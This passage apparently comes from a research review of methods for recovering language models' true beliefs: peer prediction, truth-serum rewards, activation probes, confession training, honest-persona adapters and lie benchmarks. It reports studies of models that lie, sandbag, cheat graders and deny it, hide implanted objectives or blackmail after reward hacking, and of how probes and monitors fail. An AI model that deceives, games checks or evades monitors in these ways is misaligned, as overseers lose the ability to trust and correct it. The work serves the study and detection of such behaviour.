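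Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. The supervisors had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and the models they scored had 2, 8 or 27 billion. Model judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the supervisor's size, and it tended to work better as the gap grew. They explain that a weak supervisor can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the answer it has just read, and a misleading answer hurts its prediction more.

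The pattern has exceptions. A supervisor with 360 million parameters scored the honest version of Qwen2.5-7B above the deceptive version on 79% of questions. A larger supervisor, Qwen2.5-3B, did so on only 44%, which is worse than chance.

Detecting deception also differs from detecting errors. In another test, the correlation between peer prediction scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a supervisor of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, the correlation was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues reply that such correlations are always low when one variable is simply right or wrong, and that the correlation is 0.50 when they average scores and accuracy within each subject. Their reply explains why the correlations are small, but not why one is negative.

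The correlation also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is awkward for a method intended for questions without an answer key, because the high correlation was in mathematics, where developers can most easily check answers.

### The truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to train models not to give in to users. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user statement meant to get the model to agree. For each training question, the model wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people would answer "true". These 64 responses served as the group, and their truth-serum scores were the rewards in GRPO.

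In this setup, the 64 responses share a common prior because they come from the same model and prompt. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group, a sycophantic response receives a lower reward on average than an honest one. The proof assumes that sycophancy affects only what the model reports, so each response either gives the model's own view or copies the user's.

The experiment used the truth serum to train SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, then tested it on 100 new questions. The user's statement changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the statement present rose from 80% to 93%. When the model was instead rewarded for correct answers, the statement changed 5% of its answers, so the truth serum did about as well without an answer key.

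The results for other models were weaker. On the same kind of question, the method barely changed how often Llama, Qwen and Gemma models gave in, although the Qwen model had given in less to begin with. In longer conversations, all five models held their position for more turns on average, but the improvement was statistically significant in only three. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment once. The method also used about 80 times as much computing power as training on synthetic examples with known answers, which reduced changed answers to 1%.

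Some of the improvement may have come from correcting confusion about which claim to judge, rather than from reducing sycophancy. In one example from Mytsyk and colleagues, a user claims that Erdenet is the capital of Mongolia, and the model is asked whether the capital is Ulaanbaatar. The model reasons that the user is wrong and then answers "false". The paper describes this as following the user, but the model seems to have judged the user's claim instead of answering the question.

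It is also unclear which part of the reward reduced sycophancy. Rewarding only the predictions, which gives no direct reward for either answer, reduced it nearly as much as the full score. Two versions of a "robust" truth serum, which has a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups, produced no significant reduction. A simpler scheme, the peer truth serum, did reduce sycophancy. It rewards a response for matching another one, and gives a larger reward if the shared answer has been rare. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers is what reduces sycophancy, but note that the robust versions also gave noisier rewards.

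#### When the answers collapse

If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with complete confidence, every score is zero. Because the scores are identical, the model learns nothing from that question, even if the answer is wrong.

The reward can also help push a group into this state. In one group, 62 of the 64 responses answered "false" to a stereotype about the people of Cape Verde. One of those 62 predicted that 57% of people would answer "true", and another predicted 60%. If the whole group had predicted 60%, "false" would have scored about 0.9, because it was far more common than predicted. The researchers wanted the answer "false", but a wrong answer would have earned just as much if it had been equally common and the group had underestimated it by the same amount.

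Two of Mytsyk and colleagues' training runs collapsed. In one, they had removed the reward for accurate predictions, and the model ended up giving the same answer to nearly every question. Its accuracy fell to about 50%, but it appeared free of sycophancy because it almost never changed its answer in response to the user. The other run trained a Phi-3 model with the full reward. For that run, they used an earlier version of the model, which they chose by checking its accuracy against the answer key that the method is supposed to do without.

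### When models share the same error

If reward training has changed how strongly the model believes something, its honest answer will report the distorted belief. Suppose only 3% of the group now know that Philadelphia isn't the capital, and everyone predicts that 90% will answer yes.

| Group | Answer | Share who gave it (%) | Share predicted (%) | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% know the capital | Yes | 80 | 92 | −0.14 |
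| 20% know the capital | No | 20 | 7 | 1.11 |
| 3% know the capital | Yes | 97 | 90 | 0.07 |
| 3% know the capital | No | 3 | 10 | −1.20 |

In the second group, the truth serum rewards the error and heavily penalises the few correct answers. Training on these scores would make correct answers even rarer.

Mytsyk and colleagues give a similar case. If the group predicts an even split but the model's own view matches the user's 90% of the time, always agreeing with the user earns 0.59, while honest reporting earns 0.37. They reply that agreement does the least damage here, because the model already believes what the user said. That is reasonable if the user is right. But if the model learned a false belief from an earlier reward, these cases most need correcting. They acknowledge that their method would preserve a model's false beliefs.

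Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. At that correlation, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) is about 3.5. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer.

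Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether groups of models could find the truth anyway. They pooled 125 answers to each question from five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and tried five ways of choosing between yes and no. One was the "surprisingly popular" rule, which, like the truth serum, favours the answer that is more common than predicted. No method consistently beat taking a single answer. On 35 very hard expert questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. (Those questions came from an exam whose creators had screened out questions that leading models could answer, so this probably exaggerates how misleading the rule usually is.)

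Shared knowledge doesn't explain all the agreement. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models a random string of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with correlations up to 0.35.

Mytsyk and colleagues cite this work as a reason to reward surprising answers instead of common ones. But the surprisingly popular rule already does that, and it was no more reliable than majority voting. Their better defence is that they use the score for training, not for choosing an answer, and that accuracy rose in their main experiment. It could rise because SmolLM3-3B usually answered correctly when the user didn't interfere.

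Agreement between models can be good evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers vary. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used a panel of different models to choose among 12 solutions to each competition maths problem. On one set of problems, the panel did as well as a selector that knew the answers. Such problems have many possible wrong answers, so models that err independently will rarely agree on the same one. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and a popular misconception can lead many models to give it.

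Qiu and colleagues considered the objection that their method just rewards similarity to an honest majority. They repeated the detection test with models from different families, and also with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and small supervisors still did well. Results were similar for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF. Such a model is closer to the distortions that reward produces than one prompted to lie.

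In a test with four copies of Llama and a supervisor of 7 billion parameters, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one copy was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a much smaller supervisor, honest answers scored higher more often, though results were mixed when three copies were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover a single model deceiving alone, and that collusion needs further research. Their training experiment doesn't show that the method can repair a model when most of its peers are also distorted, because three of the four copies had no instruction to deceive.

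Most models in a group can be deceptive without colluding. If several developers train on ratings from people who like confident answers, their models may all learn to overclaim independently. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains approximately the best policy when models start with different beliefs, provided there are enough models and supervisors and their beliefs are drawn from the same varied population. This protects against a lie tailored to one supervisor's peculiarities. But beliefs common in the population may still be false, and the experiments tested deceptive models, not models that sincerely shared a false belief.

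Developers can look for shared errors by mixing in questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method, and Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing supervisors in a similar way. But a panel that does well on checkable facts may still share a bias on questions whose answers nobody can check.

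## Can a model's belief be obtained by a route that reward has not shaped?

When reward has distorted a model's ordinary answers, researchers may still be able to find its beliefs elsewhere. They have looked in its internal activations, in a second output rewarded only for honesty, in reports from a separately trained "honest persona", and in the answers it gives when nothing pressures it to lie. All of these methods study a model that reward has already changed, so they are better at detecting a false report than a distorted belief.

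### Reading the truth from activations

Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the underlying problem in a 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and a thief fools the security camera. The AI may know the diamond is gone even though the picture looks normal. People could train a second system, a reporter, to answer questions about the diamond, using cases where they can check the answer. But a reporter that translates what the AI knows would do no better on those cases than one that predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude. The two disagree only when the camera is wrong, and people have no correct labels for those cases.

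In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to train a probe without any labels. A model reads a statement and its negation, and the probe turns the activations for each into a probability, p for the statement and p′ for the negation. Training minimises the average of

(p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′)²

over many pairs. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 50% every time.

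But negating a statement can reverse other properties besides its truth. If the user believes a statement, "the user agrees with this" is true of the statement and false of its negation, so a probe for the user's opinion could satisfy the formula just as well. Farquhar and colleagues raised this kind of objection in 2023 and found that such methods tend to pick up whichever suitable feature is most prominent. In a sycophantic model, that feature could easily be the user's opinion.

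Probes trained on labelled facts have also had trouble with negation, though this depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts in early layers misclassified almost all negated facts, while probes in the middle layers handled them well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

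#### Do probes survive reward training?

Reward training can make a probe unreliable even when nobody trains the model to evade it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.376 after RLVR, worse than guessing. The paper shows that a problem with the probe could explain this result, even if the models had neither stopped representing the truth nor learned to hide it.

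In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. Training rewards the model for telling an ally the true bit and telling a rival the opposite. After training, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model gave rivals the false answer every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked 99.4% of pairs in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

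The first probe failed because, in conversations with allies, the true bit is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained on those conversations can't learn to distinguish the two. With rivals, the model is supposed to give the false bit, so a probe that has learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give will mistake the false bit for the true one. The same ambiguity might explain why Bottman and Oblomkov's probe shifted towards the false answer in models that had learned to bluff.

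Jayabahu's better probe needs examples of the model lying, labeled with the truth, and a developer who hasn't yet caught the model lying won't have them. It also had about twice as much training data as the first probe. And because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may just have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still recover it, but only from deeper layers. That model was following an instruction to deceive, because reward training never produced a model that lied reliably in this version.

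Recovering a fact from the activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the better probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

Sycophancy is particularly hard for truth probes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and facts within fiction. The probes transferred well from one kind to another but did little better than chance on sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Post-training seems partly responsible. In two Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy before post-training and 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards.

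Some of the answers that Ying and colleagues classed as sycophantic lies may have been sincere. They asked a model a science or maths question, then asked it again with a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD, and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie, but if the model had come to believe the new answer, a perfect truth probe would not flag it. A probe trained on every kind of truth together, including sycophancy, did well, but it may have learned to detect deference as well as falsehood.

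Reward distorts a probe's readings most directly when developers include the probe's score in the reward. Training can then increase the reward by changing the model's activations so that the probe scores them wrongly. Jayabahu cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which probes that scored each token separately were highly vulnerable to this, while some that combined evidence from the whole text remained robust. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests another defence, continuing to train the probes as the model changes.

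### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a coding task therefore keeps any reward it got for cheating, and gets additional reward if it admits to it.

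A model could still try to fool the judge that scores its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward in the answer. A false denial might also have a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge, but an honest admission might convince the judge 90% of the time because the model can show exactly how it cheated. Honesty then has the higher expected reward in the confession. This is Bottman and Oblomkov's condition again, with equal rewards for honesty and bluffing.

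OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The same judge scored both the model's answers and its confessions. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

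OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess 4.4% of the time. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all answers, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

Most of the missed cases came from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues later found that a newer round of training made models much more likely to admit bad behaviour on most tests, but apparently less so on a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. In most of these failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it did so to avoid a score that would block its deployment.

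They also compared confessions with chains of thought as evidence for an automated monitor. In many of the tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint or a bias had influenced the model's answer, and it often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Sycophancy is an influence of this kind, and a model can't confess to it without detecting that the user's opinion has changed its answer.

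If reward has changed what the model believes, the model can sincerely confess that it followed every instruction and still be wrong about the facts. The confession reward also depends on what the judge accepts, so training would not correct a misconception that the judge shares.

The two rewards are separate, but they train the same weights, so training for one purpose can affect the other. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans* that training models to admit factual errors made them more likely to admit hidden objectives, even under pressure to conceal them. By contrast, *AuditBench* (2026) reports that training models to resist questioning made them confess less often to hidden behaviours that researchers had given them.

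A model's confession can also be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted behaviour gave a specific and alarming confession, and the wording of the question largely determined its details.

### An honest persona in a separate adapter

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) keep the honest report separate from the main model's weights by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on or off. The adapter stays off while the model answers. They then switch it on and insert an instruction for the model to review what it just did. The review ends with a verdict of "pass" or "fail". They delete it before the conversation continues, so training the adapter can't change the main model's behaviour.

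To train the persona, Dietz and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that invited misbehaviour such as flattery. After the main model answered, Claude was given the instructions that had produced the answer and wrote a first-person review. The team collected 28,321 examples on 11 topics from several models.

The main test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned to exploit invented biases in a reward model, such as higher scores for needless population figures, and to deny doing so. Half of the reviewed answers showed such a bias. The table compares the persona with the same model reviewing itself and with an ordinary Llama model reviewing the same answers.

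| Reviewer | Biased answers detected (%) | Clean answers passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The biased model, without the adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary Llama | 46.1 | 98.3 |
| Honest persona, adapter on while rereading the answer | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Honest persona, adapter on only after the answer | 78.0 | 91.5 |

Dietz and colleagues emphasise the persona's improvement over the biased model, which scored zero because researchers had trained it to deny everything. The ordinary Llama model is a fairer comparison. It detected almost half of the biased answers from the text alone, and the persona still did much better. Some of the persona's reviews named the invented biases, which it couldn't have learned from its own training examples.

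The last row of the table comes closest to reading the main model's original thoughts. When the adapter is on during rereading, it alters the internal states that the persona reports on. Leaving those states unaltered lowered accuracy. A persona trained on the biased model's own answers did somewhat better this way, at 87.3% overall, but failed 22% of clean answers. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the result for the best of several review prompts.

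A persona could also learn to predict what Claude would write without consulting anything the main model knows. To estimate how much of the persona's accuracy came from self-knowledge, the researchers swapped the system prompts between answers in another model, Gemma. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points when the persona had learned from Gemma's own answers and was judging them, and by 4.5 points when it did the same with answers from Qwen, where Gemma had no original reasoning to recall. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge. This is only a rough estimate, since Gemma's and Qwen's answers may have differed in other ways.

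The persona did very badly at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. This gap is serious because unsupported claims are one of the main things that reward can encourage.

The adapter can't change the main model, but rewards for the main model have shaped nearly all of the weights that the persona uses. If those rewards have changed a credence, an honest persona would report the changed one.

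### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Researchers can also look for lies without access to a model's weights, by asking about the same fact in two situations. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues give a model a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement. They compare its claim with its answers to neutral questions and count a contradiction as a lie.

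In a 2025 benchmark of 30 models, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more. The researchers also removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been honest. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or told the truth.

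Scores have since improved a lot. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private questions, lists honesty scores from about 42% to 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models already have successors.

These scores are less impressive than they sound because they measure how often a model doesn't lie, which includes cases where it refuses to commit or has no consistent belief. According to Scale Labs, such cases make up about 25 to 35% of responses, so a model that scores 96% could be openly honest in only 61 to 71% of cases. It could even raise its score by answering the neutral questions inconsistently.

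Like other consistency tests, the comparison will miss a false claim if reward has taught the model to make the same false claim when asked neutral questions. Training could also teach a model to resist the kinds of pressure in the benchmark without making it more honest elsewhere. The private questions help detect models that have memorised the public ones, but the same writers produced both sets, and both cover the same kinds of situation.

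### Does a stated belief affect anything else?

A belief should affect more than the answer to one question. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs in models using many invented documents that treated a claim as true. They then tested whether a model used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally as it does real knowledge. The implanted beliefs often passed these tests.

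*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) added a harder test by checking whether an implanted belief changes what a model learns later. The test relied on a known side effect of reward training. A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may start misbehaving elsewhere, for example by blackmailing someone or framing a colleague. This wider misbehavior mostly doesn't happen if the training prompt describes cheating as acceptable in this case.

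Jose and Stastny tried to give a Llama model the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model seemed to accept the idea, as it praised cheating, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its average scores for misbehaviour in four training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

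So a belief can pass all the usual tests and still fail to guide later learning as a sincere belief might. But the experiment doesn't prove that the model lacked a sincere belief that cheating is acceptable. That idea is closer to a value than to a fact, and the documents may have strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny also used documents to link cheating with a style of moral reasoning that the model didn't already associate with it, and learning to cheat then made the model reason that way. They conclude that documents can create new associations more easily than they can override old ones. Højmark and colleagues also had more success with invented documents. The documents' claims about the grader greatly changed how often o3 broke its promise.

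Reward could also help a false belief pass these tests. A model that earns reward for defending a conclusion may keep defending it against every challenge, as Howe and Carroll's models did with their trained choices. Standing firm would then result from the distortion, so it wouldn't be evidence that reward hadn't shaped the belief.

### How can researchers check a method when they don't know the belief?

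To test whether a method recovers a model's beliefs, researchers need cases where they already know what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that this requirement is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, might have come to believe that it is green, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

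Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 new test models. For each one, they wrote instructions describing a secret, collected an open Qwen model's answers while it followed them, and had GPT-5.5 lightly edit the answers. They then trained the Qwen model on the edited answers without the instructions. One of the resulting models believes that the user is a woman and chooses feminine word forms when translating a sentence about the user into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. On new questions where the user's gender was relevant, these models acted on the implanted belief in 60% of cases for the older version of Qwen and 78% for the newer one. The researchers also kept only the test answers in which the chain of thought clearly mentioned the secret.

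They tried four lie detectors on these models. Two were probes, one applied to the model's answer and the other to its reply when asked whether it had lied. The third used the model's answers to unrelated questions, and the fourth was another language model that read the chain of thought. The table gives median results for the first three. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

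| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes did badly partly because of the cutoff. An AUROC of 0.75 means that they still usually ranked lies above honest answers, but the first was barely better than guessing at the cutoff Cooney and colleagues had set in advance. Training wasn't the only cause, since the first probe and the unrelated questions also did badly when the researchers used prompts, rather than training, to produce the secret about gender. The probe on the reply did well with those prompts, so its drop probably came from training.

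The language model that read the chain of thought did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected cases in which the chain of thought revealed the secret, which gave this detector an advantage it wouldn't have with a model whose reasoning omitted the secret. Any test set has some version of this problem, because researchers can include only lies they can already verify.

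Detectors that work on such models may also fail on lies reward produces. The test models learned by imitating answers Qwen gave under instructions, so they may represent their lies much as a prompted model does. A probe may even learn to recognise traces of the training. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) finds that probes distinguished honest from dishonest answers much better after models had been trained on wrong answers, but acknowledges that the probes may have picked up signs of that training. None of the 13 test models had learned to evade the detectors, either.

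Jose and Stastny's experiment exposed a different weakness of implanted beliefs, which is that they may be shallower than the tests suggest. If so, a detector that fails to find such a belief may be correct.

Some researchers look for deception that they didn't put into the model themselves. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that already censor certain facts. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studies agents whose business goals conflict with honesty, such as a customer service agent dealing with someone who is owed a refund. Before further training, a Llama agent deceived people in 21% of cases. Training that favoured the business raised this to between 23 and 25%, and training that favoured honesty lowered it to 17 or 18%. Such cases are more natural than deception that researchers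 build in, but effects this small make it hard to test whether a detector can track what training changed.

All of these tests check for hidden beliefs. To test for distorted beliefs, researchers could adapt the marked-card test for models by rewarding two copies of a base model for opposite answers. They would first measure the base model's credence, which this reward can't have shaped. A method that avoids the reward's influence should then recover roughly that credence from both copies. If the method recovers opposite credences, either the reward has changed the beliefs themselves or the method is picking up what the copies were trained to report.
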